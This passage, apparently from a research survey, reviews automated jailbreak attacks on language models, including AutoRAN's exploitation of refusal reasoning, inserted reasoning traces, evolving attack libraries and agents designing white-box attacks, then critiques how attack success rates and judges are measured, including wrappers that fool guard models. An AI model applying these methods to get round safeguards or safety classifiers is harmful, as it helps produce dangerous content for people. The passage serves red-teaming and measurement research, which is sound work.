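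The toy search for rhyming replies illustrates what text adds. Suppose a wrapper asks for a short paragraph for children, and the target answers in plain prose, which scores 0. There are six ways to change one of the three attributes, and only the switch to verse helps. A program that tries the six in random order needs 3.5 attempts on average. If the trace includes a remark that paragraphs don't normally rhyme, an attacker model can switch to verse on its next attempt. The remark could also be wrong or irrelevant, and would then mislead the search.

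In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) separated explaining a failed attack from writing the next one. Explanations from the target's own session worked better than those from a separate critic, because that session contains the target's observations, constraints and available reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered the success of later attacks by 6% to 17%. The target was worse at writing new attacks, so Kang and colleagues recommend leaving that to a separate attacker model.

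Most of these systems put the feedback into the attacker model's prompt, which grows with every attempt. *Red-TTT* (2026) instead changes the attacker model's weights during the attack. In each round, the attacker writes a group of candidates, a judge scores the target's replies, and a training step makes the better candidates more likely. The attacker doesn't need its history in the prompt, but it learns from scores rather than explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also trains its attacker model, but before the attack begins.

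### AutoRAN

*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds its search around the reasoning a target shows when it refuses. The attacker is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with most of its refusal behaviour removed. It refuses fewer than 2% of harmful requests, whereas the commercial targets refused more than 98% when asked directly. The attacker is also much less capable than the targets.

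The attacker model first writes a rough outline of how to carry out the request. It then works the outline into a ready-made template that gives the request a context, and sends the result to the target. The attacker model scores the reply from 1 to 10, and 7 or more counts as a success. What it does after a failure depends on the reply:

- After a flat refusal with no trace, it starts again with a new template.
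- After a refusal with a trace, it looks for the target's objection and adds text that responds to it.
- After a weak or evasive answer, it rewrites the prompt to make the aim clearer.

Every revised prompt goes into a new conversation, so the target never receives the earlier attempts. The search stops after ten turns.

AutoRAN succeeded on every request with all four main targets, according to the attacker model's own scores. The table totals the results for 154 requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The last column shows how many of these successes GPT-4o also counted as successes when it scored the same replies.

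| Target model | Succeeded on first turn | Succeeded later | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 152 | 2 | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 150 | 4 | 145 |
| o4-mini | 111 | 43 | 152 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97 | 57 | 145 |

A successful attack cost one to two cents and took about half a minute. Results were similar on the newer Gemini 3, where GPT-4o confirmed 86% to 94% of the successes, depending on the benchmark.

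Of AutoRAN's 616 successes in the table, 510 came on the first turn, before the attacker model had received any feedback, so feedback can't explain most of them. Feedback mattered more on o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 100 of the 308 successes needed at least one revision.

The drafted outline seems to matter far more than the revisions. When Liang and colleagues removed it and kept only the template, success on AdvBench fell to 8% with o3, 12% with o4-mini and 24% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The target model evidently added a good deal to the outline and did not just repeat an answer the attacker model had already written there. The attacker's own reasoning scored between 5.6 and 6.5 on average, below the threshold for success, while o4-mini's replies scored between 9.1 and 9.6.

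Liang and colleagues also compared AutoRAN with Mousetrap, an attack that applies predefined transformations to a request and does not adapt them to refusals. On HarmBench, Mousetrap's judge scored both attacks, and AutoRAN succeeded on 82% to 98% of requests while Mousetrap succeeded on 22% to 26%. On o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly all of AutoRAN's successes came on the first turn, so its lead on those two models must come from the initial prompt rather than from feedback.

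### When the trace is hidden or summarised

AutoRAN's abstract describes visible reasoning as a critical weakness. Liang and colleagues tested this by running the search with the reasoning trace hidden from the attacker model, which could then respond only to the final answer. GPT-4o judged the results.

| Target and benchmark | Success with trace | Success without | Queries with trace | Queries without |
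|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, AdvBench | 100% | 96% | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| o4-mini, StrongREJECT | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| o4-mini, HarmBench | 100% | 96% | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AdvBench | 96% | 92% | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, StrongREJECT | 94.4% | 90.7% | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HarmBench | 92% | 86% | 1.76 | 1.98 |

Hiding the trace made the attack worse in all six comparisons, so it probably has some effect. But the effect is small. The attack had five fewer successes out of 154 with o4-mini and seven fewer with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each success took at most a quarter of a query more on average.

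Elsewhere in the paper, Liang and colleagues write that many attacks on the more robust models would fail if those models hid their reasoning, because the attacker model often used the trace. On HarmBench, for example, it used the trace for 14 requests, or 28% of its successes with o4-mini. Yet hiding the trace reduced the number of successes there by only two. For most of those 14 requests, the search must have found another attack that worked, for instance by starting again with a new template.

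The figures on how often the attacker model used the trace are also inconsistent. By these figures, 26% of the HarmBench successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash came from revisions based on the trace, but 49 of the 50 requests succeeded on the first turn and needed no revision.

*BRAINWASHEDLLM* (Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav, 2026) notes that OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning of its o-series models from users. The o4-mini traces that AutoRAN used were therefore presumably summaries, so its experiment compared a summary with no trace at all. A full trace might help an attacker more than a summary, but AutoRAN's experiments don't test this.

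Kang and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect from removing reasoning, but the figures are not directly comparable because their targets were agents and they used the target's own criticism. *SAGE-CoT*, a conference submission, describes reliance on visible traces during attack construction as a limitation of earlier methods. AutoRAN depends on these traces less than that description suggests. A developer who hides the trace removes a useful source of feedback, but an attacker with a good first prompt mostly doesn't need it.

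### An attack built without the target

Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues built their attack, BrainwashedLLM, by training a small reasoning model offline until it reasons about harmful requests without refusing. For each request, the small model writes a reasoning trace, which they place at the start of the reasoning of a larger model, the target. The target then continues as if it had written the trace itself. The training uses only the small model's reasoning, so they don't query the target until the attack is ready.

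The table gives the share of requests that succeeded at least once in five attempts, with two automated judges having to agree.

| Target model | Plain request | With the inserted trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.24 | 0.74 |

Allowing five attempts raises the figures in both columns. The plain requests and those with inserted traces had the same number of attempts, so the traces helped.

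All the figures in the table are multiples of 0.02, which suggests a test set of 50 requests. The small model was also trained on 50 requests, taken from AdvBench. If these were the same 50, the test provides little evidence of how well the traces would work for unfamiliar requests. The small model itself, however, also answered harmful requests from a separate benchmark.

Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues compared their attack, BrainwashedLLM, with H-CoT and Mousetrap, which they describe as needing contact with the target while the attack is being built. Those two attacks scored between 0.80 and 1.00 on the same four models, at most 16 points above BrainwashedLLM on any of them. Each attack used its own set of requests, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the comparison fits AutoRAN's first-turn results in showing that a model can write an effective attack before it sees any replies.

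The attacker must be able to insert a reasoning trace, so Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues exclude models with hidden reasoning, such as OpenAI's o-series. Being able to read the trace matters less, since a service could display its model's full reasoning and still prevent users from inserting any. All four targets were open-weight models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, where they controlled the whole input. They call this black-box access because they did not use the target's weights or gradients, but it gives an attacker more control than a customer of a commercial service usually has. AE-CoT needs less control because it puts its imitation trace in the user's message.

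### Searching over combinations of strategies

An attacker model can also store what it learns and reuse it on later requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system, keeps a library of attack strategies that a model has extracted from successful attempts, each filed under the text of the refusal it overcame. When a target refuses, the program looks up similar refusals and gives the attacker model the strategies that worked against them.

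AutoDAN-Turbo writes one prompt per turn from the strategies it retrieves. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) adds two methods that try more options. Best-of-N writes N prompts from the same strategies, sends them all to the target and keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search looks for good combinations of strategies. It tests W strategies one at a time, pairs each with every other strategy in a larger pool, keeps the best W pairs, and can then extend those pairs in the same way.

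They tested both on 400 HarmBench requests, with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker model and the scorer.

| Target model | One prompt per turn | Best of 8 | Beam search, W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.9% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 26.1% | 33.7% |

Liu and Xiao conclude that combining strategies is especially useful against well-defended models. The two methods had very different query budgets, however. Best of 8 sends eight prompts per turn. If the pool holds K strategies, a beam search that stops at pairs sends

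W + W × (K − 1)

prompts per turn. The pool must be larger than the beam, so with W = 8 it holds at least nine strategies, and the search sends at least 8 + 8 × 8 = 72 prompts. For that ninefold increase, it gained about two percentage points over Best of 8 on each Llama model and 7.6 on o4-mini. Best-of-N with 72 prompts might have closed some or all of the gap.

The results for o4-mini also show how hard it is to compare success rates from different papers. Beam search reached 33.7% on it, while AutoRAN reached 100% on 50 HarmBench requests with an average of under two queries. AutoRAN may well be the better attack, but the replies were scored differently. Liu and Xiao used HarmBench's own classifier, whereas Liang and colleagues used general-purpose models, and they found that AutoRAN's templates tend to produce structured outlines rather than the complete text HarmBench requests ask for.

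### Reasoning models as attackers

In AutoRAN and AutoDAN-Reasoning, a program decides when the attacker model revises and what to keep. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, left those decisions to the attacker. They gave four reasoning models a system prompt with a harmful goal and general advice on persuasion, then had each hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. The attacker could plan in its reasoning trace, which the target did not receive. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in February 2026.

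The study's headline result is a success rate of 97.14% across all model combinations. This means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one attacker got at least one target to give a reply with the highest harm score. The share of conversations that succeeded could be much lower, because each request was tried in 36 conversations, one for each pairing of the four attackers and nine targets. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of requests would succeed at least once.

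The separate rates for attackers and targets are more informative. An attacker's rate counts the requests on which it succeeded with any of the nine targets:

| Attacker model | Requests with a top harm score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

A target's rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the four attackers succeeded, so the average conversation succeeded less often than the rate suggests. The rate was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61% for GPT-4o, 34% for o4-mini and 2.9%, or two requests, for Claude 4 Sonnet.

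When Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests to the targets directly, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than 4.3% of them. The conversations therefore made a difference, although they gave each target up to 40 chances per request to produce such a reply (ten turns with each of four attackers), while the direct test gave it only one.

The attackers failed in different ways. Qwen3 235B often told the target which tactics it planned to use, or lost track of its role and began arguing for safety. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop once they had a harmful answer, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

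Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the attackers' success to their ability to reason and plan. The experiment can't establish this, because all four attackers were reasoning models, with no ordinary language model for comparison. The attackers also showed little creativity beyond the tactics listed in their system prompt. The study does show that a person could run such attacks in 2025 with a commercial model and a single system prompt, without writing a search program.

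### Coding agents that rewrite attacks

RedDarwin gives the attacker model more to change. Ma and colleagues turned 47 published attacks into programs, and a coding agent based on the model Kimi K3 can edit the whole program, including any search procedure, calls to other models or rules for a conversation. *AutoRISE* (2026) had already proposed searching over the code of attack strategies instead of individual prompts, and *AgenticRed* (2026) described a model that designs whole attack systems using text and numerical feedback.

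RedDarwin's agent runs an attack on 50 AdvBench requests against four development targets, studies the full transcripts, changes the attack's code and runs it again. RedDarwin keeps the new version only if it beats the old one, but the agent can still learn from the transcripts of rejected versions.

Revising single attacks in this way raised average success from 18.8% to 47.3%. Of the 47 attacks, 44 improved and three got worse. The largest gain was from 0.5% to 95%, while AutoDAN-Turbo fell from 13.5% to 2.5%.

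RedDarwin can also combine two attacks. It chooses parents by how well their earlier offspring did, not by how well the parents do themselves. For each attack i, it keeps a probability distribution over the attack's value as a parent, θᵢ:

θᵢ ~ Beta(1 + Σ R(c), 1 + Σ (1 − R(c)))

The sums run over the attack's offspring c, and R(c) is the average success rate of offspring c across the development targets. A Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1, and Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b). Each offspring adds its success rate to the first parameter and its failure rate to the second.

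Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Attack | Own success | Success of its offspring | Distribution of θ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% and 40% | Beta(1.7, 2.3) | 0.43 |
| B | 20% | 80% and 90% | Beta(2.7, 1.3) | 0.68 |
| C | 40% | none yet | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |

If the program draws a random value of θ for each attack and picks the attacks with the highest draws as parents, B is the most likely parent, although it is the weakest attack on its own. C has no record, so its draw could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it is higher than B's about 32% of the time. If B had ten offspring with an average success of 85%, its distribution would be Beta(9.5, 2.5), and C's draw would be higher only 21% of the time. The program therefore tries unproven attacks often at first and less often once it has found good parents.

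Ma and colleagues made only 15 combinations, so this rule had little data to learn from. Each combination had two parents, and only 14 different attacks filled those 30 places. One attack was used seven times, while 34 of the 47 published attacks were never used as parents. On average, a combination did 10.7 percentage points better than its stronger parent.

One rejected combination supports judging parents by their offspring. It succeeded on 36.5% of the development runs, 24 percentage points below its stronger parent. The agent later combined part of it with another attack, and the result succeeded on all 50 requests against all four development targets.

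Combining specific parents may not be essential, though. The agent's 15 combinations averaged 84.0%, and the ten attacks it wrote with no assigned parents averaged 83.2%. For those ten, it could still draw on the existing attacks and the record of what had worked. Its ability to use that material may matter more than the rule for choosing parents.

### RedDarwin with ten queries

Ma and colleagues then gave the finished library to the coding agent and allowed it up to ten calls to the target for each of 50 StrongREJECT requests. The agent could choose an attack, modify it and respond to the target's replies. It succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.6-Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against GPT-5.6-Sol, it needed no more than four queries for any request. That result may partly reflect the development process, which used a sibling model, GPT-5.6-Luna.

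TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and a third system did worse than RedDarwin with the same ten queries. On GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, RedDarwin succeeded more often on its first query than any of them did within ten. The limit especially disadvantaged TAP, which was configured to search up to ten levels deep. With four branches from each prompt, ten queries would run out on the second level.

A smaller test on Gemini 3.8 Flash indicates how much the library contributed. It used 20 requests, two different agents and again ten queries per request.

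| Agent | No library | Published attacks only | Published and evolved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 30% | not tested | 50% |

For Kimi K3, the published attacks and the evolved ones each added 25 percentage points. Each gain represents only five requests, so the two contributions may not be equal. The same library helped Grok 4.6 less, which suggests that success also depends on how well the agent uses the library.

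The figure of ten queries excludes most of the work. Ma and colleagues note that their comparison does not equalise the use of other models. It also excludes the work of building the library. Developing one attack took an average of 156 requests to the coding agent's model, about 305,000 tokens of new input and nearly seven hours. All 72 candidates would therefore take roughly 11,000 requests and 500 hours, though many of those hours may have run in parallel. These totals don't include queries to the development targets. With 50 requests and four targets, scoring each candidate once takes 14,400 attack runs, some of which involve several queries.

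An attacker has to build the library only once, after which anyone with a copy can use it on new requests. A developer who limits repeated attempts on one account would therefore not stop an attack that usually works within the first few queries. But the developer could notice the thousands of queries needed to build the library, if the attacker sent them to that developer's models.

### Agents that design white-box attacks

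*Claudini* (2026) applies the same approach to attacks that need a model's weights. Coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, receive more than 30 existing GCG-style methods and write new optimisation algorithms, which produce the attack text. In one test, the target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open reasoning model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm made it misclassify 80% of 40 harmful queries not used in the search, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

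Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. The agents also depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. On a separate optimisation task, where lower loss is better, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it started with the full library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone.

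## How success is scored

AE-CoT succeeded on 54% of requests against GPT-5, while RedDarwin succeeded on 100% against the newer GPT-5.6-Sol. These rates don't show which attack is better or which model is weaker, because the tests used different requests, judges, numbers of attempts and thresholds for success. Li and colleagues counted an AE-CoT attack as successful if a reply scored 3 or more out of 5, whereas Ma and colleagues required a 5 for RedDarwin.

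In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates often can't support researchers' conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer. Drawing on statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences, they explain that researchers compare unlike quantities and use measurements with low validity, meaning that they don't capture what they are supposed to. AE-CoT's and RedDarwin's percentages are unlike quantities. A judge that mistakes a refusal for an answer makes a measurement less valid.

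### The parts of a success rate

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests that count as successes. With n requests and k attempts at each, most of these studies calculate

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ maxⱼ S(qᵢ, yᵢⱼ) ≥ t ]

Here yᵢⱼ is the reply to attempt j at request qᵢ, S is the judge's score and t is the threshold. The maximum takes the highest score among the replies to each request. The bracket equals 1 if that score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Changing the requests, the judge, t or k can change the ASR even if the attack and the target model stay the same.

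| Test | Requests | Judge | What counts as success | Attempts per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-CoT | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4o | 3 or more, from 0 to 5 | About 30 |
| ContextualJailbreak | 50 from HarmBench | gpt-oss-120b | 4 or more, from 0 to 5 | Up to 100 |
| RedDarwin, used by an agent | 50 from StrongREJECT | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 on a five-point scale | Up to 10 |
| M2S templates on GPT-4.1 | 230 trials with past conversations | GPT-4.1 | 0.70 or more, from 0 to 1 | One |

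For reasoning models, the score also depends on which text the judge reads. Li and colleagues scored only the final message for OpenAI's models because OpenAI's service does not provide the reasoning. This implies that they scored reasoning traces for at least some of the other models. A trace can contain harmful details even if the final answer is a refusal, so the results for different companies' models may not be fully comparable.

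### Which requests are in the test

AE-CoT's success against o1 varied widely by type of request. It succeeded on 37.5% of requests about personal harm and stalking, but on every request about financial crime, misinformation, terrorism or illegal manufacturing. Its overall success rate was 84%, but would have been about 65% if half of the test requests, instead of 8 in 50, had been about personal harm and stalking.

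Near-duplicate requests are another problem because they add little information. To limit them, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used a program to choose 50 of 278 HarmBench requests for ContextualJailbreak. The program made sure that each of the 278 was close in meaning to at least one of the 50, and it kept the shares of the five harm categories roughly the same.

The M2S test may include many harmless requests. Kim and colleagues drew conversations from 12 collections, with each collection equally likely to be picked. In six of the collections, people mostly wanted ordinary help from an assistant. If the sampling worked as described, about half of the trials came from those six. Under the instructions in the paper's appendix, the judge scores how fully a reply answers the request, so a good answer to a harmless question could count as a jailbreak.

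### Where the threshold lies

On the scale that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues use, a 3 means that a reply gives several concrete steps but omits something critical. A 4 means that a competent person could act on the reply with modest extra work, and a 5 means that even a novice could follow it. When they replayed attacks found on Llama 3.1 70B against Qwen3-8B, 92% succeeded at a threshold of 4 but only 24% at a threshold of 5.

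For 40 attacks on GPT-5, the published distribution of scores would give a success rate of 80% with a threshold of 3, 70% with 4 and 17.5% with 5. One of the 40 scores is missing from the distribution. Even if two papers use the same threshold, their judges may have different instructions, so a 4 from one may not mean the same as a 4 from the other.

The threshold can also change how large one attack's lead over another appears. Across four open models, Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, reached a score of 4 on 56% to 78% of requests, and ContextualJailbreak did so on 90% to 100%. For a score of 5, the ranges were 8% to 24% for Crescendo and 72% to 94% for ContextualJailbreak. The stricter threshold favors ContextualJailbreak because it keeps searching until it gets a 5 or runs out of attempts.

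For M2S, success fell from 65.4% at a threshold of 0.25 to 44.8% at 0.70. These figures come from separate runs, and the earlier one had only 26 valid trials, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

If every request has a 10% chance of success per attempt, and one success in 20 attempts is enough, an attack that usually fails has an attack success rate (ASR) of 88%. If half of the requests instead have a 20% chance per attempt and the other half can't succeed at all, the average chance per attempt is still 10%, but the ASR after 20 attempts is only 49%. The success rate for a single attempt is therefore not enough to calculate the rate for 20, or the reverse.

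The number of attempts can change which method looks better, as it did in Ma and colleagues' test of the RedDarwin library on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used 20 requests. The table shows the success rates after one and five queries alongside those after ten.

| Agent | Attacks available | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | None | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | Published | 10% | 50% | 50% |
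| Kimi K3 | Published and evolved | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | None | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Grok 4.6 | Published and evolved | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Kimi K3 did better with no attacks than with the published ones after one query, but after ten it did twice as well with the published ones. Grok 4.6's results also reversed. The differences at one query amount to only one or two requests, but someone who tested only first attempts could easily have concluded that the libraries were useless to Grok 4.6.

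Repetition can also make a test stricter. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) have an attacker model write between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts. They sample five replies to each prompt from a small substitute model and keep the prompt only if the judge finds all five harmful. If each reply has a 70% chance of being harmful, a prompt passes this test 17% of the time, compared with 99.8% under the more common rule that one harmful reply is enough.

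### How much could be chance

AE-CoT's 54% on GPT-5 means 27 successes in 50 requests. The Wilson interval estimates the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For an observed rate p and n requests, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. With p = 0.54 and n = 50, this is (0.578 ± 0.143)/1.077, or about 40% to 67%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new random samples of requests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval doesn't allow for judge errors, and it is too narrow if many of the requests are near-duplicates.

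Even a perfect score leaves the true success rate uncertain. RedDarwin succeeded on all 50 requests against GPT-5.6-Sol, which gives an interval of 93% to 100%. AE-CoT succeeded on all five requests in its cost test, which gives 57% to 100%. Kim and colleagues publish Wilson intervals with their results, and their interval for 103 successes in 230 trials is 38.5% to 51.2%, about half the width of the interval for AE-CoT on GPT-5.

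H-CoT, AE-CoT's predecessor, succeeded on 18 of 50 requests against GPT-5, with an interval of 24% to 50%. This overlaps with AE-CoT's interval, but the overlap doesn't show whether AE-CoT is better, because both attacks used the same requests. A fairer test counts only the requests on which exactly one attack succeeded. If AE-CoT alone succeeded on nine requests and H-CoT alone on none, equally good attacks would produce a split this uneven 0.4% of the time. If the counts were 14 and five, they would do so 6% of the time. Both cases fit the published totals, so a reader needs the results for individual requests to tell them apart.

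### A harm score that barely fits

Li and colleagues also report an average harm score of 71.6 out of 100 for AE-CoT on GPT-5. This is barely possible with a success rate of 54%. Suppose each request contributes one whole-number score from 0 to 5, which is then multiplied by 20. The 27 successes can score at most 100 each. The 23 failures fell short of the threshold of 3, so they can score at most 40 each. The highest possible average is

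(27 × 100 + 23 × 40) / 50 = 72.4

For the average harm score to reach 71.6, nearly all the successes must have scored 5 and nearly all the failures 2. At most one of the 23 failures could have been a flat refusal. Another attack, CodeAttack, also succeeded on 54% of requests, against o1-mini, but its average harm score was 43.2, which is what it would be if every success scored 4 and every failure 0.

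The calculation assumes that Li and colleagues used the same requests, judge and replies for the harm score as for the success rate, which they may not have done. They define the harm score in one place as the average severity of the generated responses, and in another as the severity of successful responses. If 71.6 is an average over successes only, it is an unremarkable 3.6 out of 5. But that definition would also change the comparison with other attacks such as H-CoT, whose harm score on GPT-5 is 29.6. If H-CoT's failures all scored 0, leaving them out of the average would raise its score to about 82, and its successful replies would be more harmful than AE-CoT's, not less.

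In AE-CoT's results by type of harm, two success rates for GPT-5 also look inconsistent with the number of requests tested. Nearly all the other models' figures fit categories of 12, 9, 8, 8, 7, 3 and 3 requests. A category of three allows only success rates of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, but GPT-5's figures in the two smallest categories are 45% and 50%. Averaging over several runs or a reporting error could produce these numbers. Until the individual scores are available, the average harm score for GPT-5 is weak evidence of how harmful its replies were.

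### Why a search finds the judge's errors

A judge's score can be written as

S = H + E

where H is how harmful the reply really is and E is the judge's error. A search keeps the candidates with the highest S. Some of them have a high H, but others have a high E, and the program can't tell the difference.

Suppose all 30 replies to a request deserve a 2, and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the 30 scores will be about 3 on average. The request would often meet AE-CoT's threshold for success, although no reply was better than the others. If the judge's errors are random, scoring the winning reply again will usually reveal the mistake. AE-CoT tests its top-scoring prompts again, but a reply that scores 3 or 4 can count as a success without a second test.

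Even rare judging errors add up over a long search. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 26% chance of passing at least one of 30 failed replies. A search with 30 attempts per request could therefore count about a quarter of the failed requests as successes, though the same error rate would hardly matter in a test with one attempt.

If the judge consistently overrates replies with a certain feature, scoring them again won't correct the error. The search will produce more and more candidates that elicit this feature, just as the database search evolved a scheduler that left out most of its transactions. In ContextualJailbreak, the judge's comments could also teach the attacker model what the judge overrates, and the same judge determines the final success rate.

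Having a different judge score the final replies is a better check. Li and colleagues did this with AE-CoT's attacks on o3-mini. The success rate was 90% with GPT-4o as judge, 80% with Qwen-Max, and 100% with both Grok-3 and GPT-5. The attack evidently did not depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, but the choice of judge changed the success rate by up to 20 percentage points. Grok-3 counted more successes than GPT-4o but gave a lower average harm score (76 compared with 86), which can happen when a judge is lenient about what passes the threshold but rarely gives top scores.

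### Changing a verdict without changing the reply

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges respond to the content of a reply or to how it sounds. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak attempts, and added fixed text before or after them. These additions are also wrappers, but around the target model's reply rather than the user's request. The added text left the reply itself unchanged, so it should not have affected the verdict.

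Nine wrappers were tested on eight judges to measure how many initially correct verdicts changed. The table shows three of the wrappers and six of the judges. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are guard models, which companies use to filter unsafe messages.

| Judge | Harmful reply after a short refusal | Harmful reply presented as course material | Refusal presented as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
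| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Refusal-phrase check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Most wrappers barely changed most judges' verdicts, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 had clear weaknesses. These errors were systematic, since the largest effect fell only from 19.9% to 18.2% when Zhou and colleagues scored each wrapped reply three times and took the majority verdict. Without a wrapper, GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.5% of replies.

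Shorter instructions fixed most of the problem with GPT-4o-mini. They told it to check only whether a reply contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. They worked much better than its general instructions, which already told it to judge content rather than tone and warned it about replies that refuse and then comply.

According to the paper, the refusal-phrase check marks a reply as safe if it matches a refusal phrase. Adding a refusal to a harmful reply should therefore have changed the check's verdicts, but none of them changed. The program must have used some further rule, so its results are weak evidence about such checks in general.

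The largest errors made harmful replies look safe. In a jailbreak search, they would lower the reported ASR and cause the program to discard attacks that worked. Errors that made refusals look harmful, which inflate the ASR, were rare. No wrapper made a language-model judge label as harmful more than 2.3% of the refusals it had classified correctly. But a search that tries dozens of candidates has many chances to find such an error.

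Judge errors can also distort comparisons between target models. If A is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then

reported ASR = s × A + f × (1 − A)

The short refusal changed 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful replies from Vicuna-13B, but only 8% for replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 80% on both of two models, every harmful reply begins with such a refusal, and the judge makes no other errors. The reported rate would be 49% for a model like Vicuna and 74% for one like GPT-4.

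Even without wrappers, all eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the 600 replies, and they disagreed about which of the four target models was safest. Zhou and colleagues also drew random samples from the same replies. With six of the seven language-model judges, the model originally ranked safest no longer ranked first in 15% to 61% of the samples. The harmful replies in this collection came from attacks that had already worked, so the models' scores were close together, and a broader test might produce a more stable ranking.

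The test has other limits. The replies came from old models, and about 60% of them broke off mid-sentence. Zhou and colleagues also used small or mid-sized chat models as judges, so the strongest current models may be harder to mislead.

### Refusal phrases and long answers

The cheapest way to score an attack is to count a reply as a success unless it contains a refusal phrase, such as an apology or a statement that the model can't help. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with GPT-4o's ratings of replies from two very small models.

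| Target model and requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, harmful coding tasks | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful coding tasks | 80.6% | 63.4% |

The phrase check gave success rates 17 to 31 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did. The difference varied, so it also affected comparisons between models. On coding tasks, Qwen looked 12 points more vulnerable than Llama under the phrase check, but less than three points more vulnerable under GPT-4o. Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap between scoring methods for PAIR on Qwen3-8B. The phrase check can overstate success because a reply without an apology may still be irrelevant, incoherent or too vague to use.

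Checking for refusal phrases failed almost completely on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, because its reasoning rarely contained the usual ones. Tan and colleagues therefore used only GPT-4o to score this model's replies. GPT-4o rated 4.0% of the AdvBench replies and 12.3% of the coding replies as harmful.

Language-model judges may also be biased towards long answers. In the M2S test on GPT-4.1, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.34 overall and between 0.41 and 0.58 within each of the five templates. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge may give wordy responses higher scores, and they recommend taking length into account. But refusals are usually short and complete answers usually long, so even a perfect judge's scores would show some correlation with length. Researchers could test for bias by padding replies with text that adds nothing and checking whether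 their scores rise.

### Human checks and useful answers

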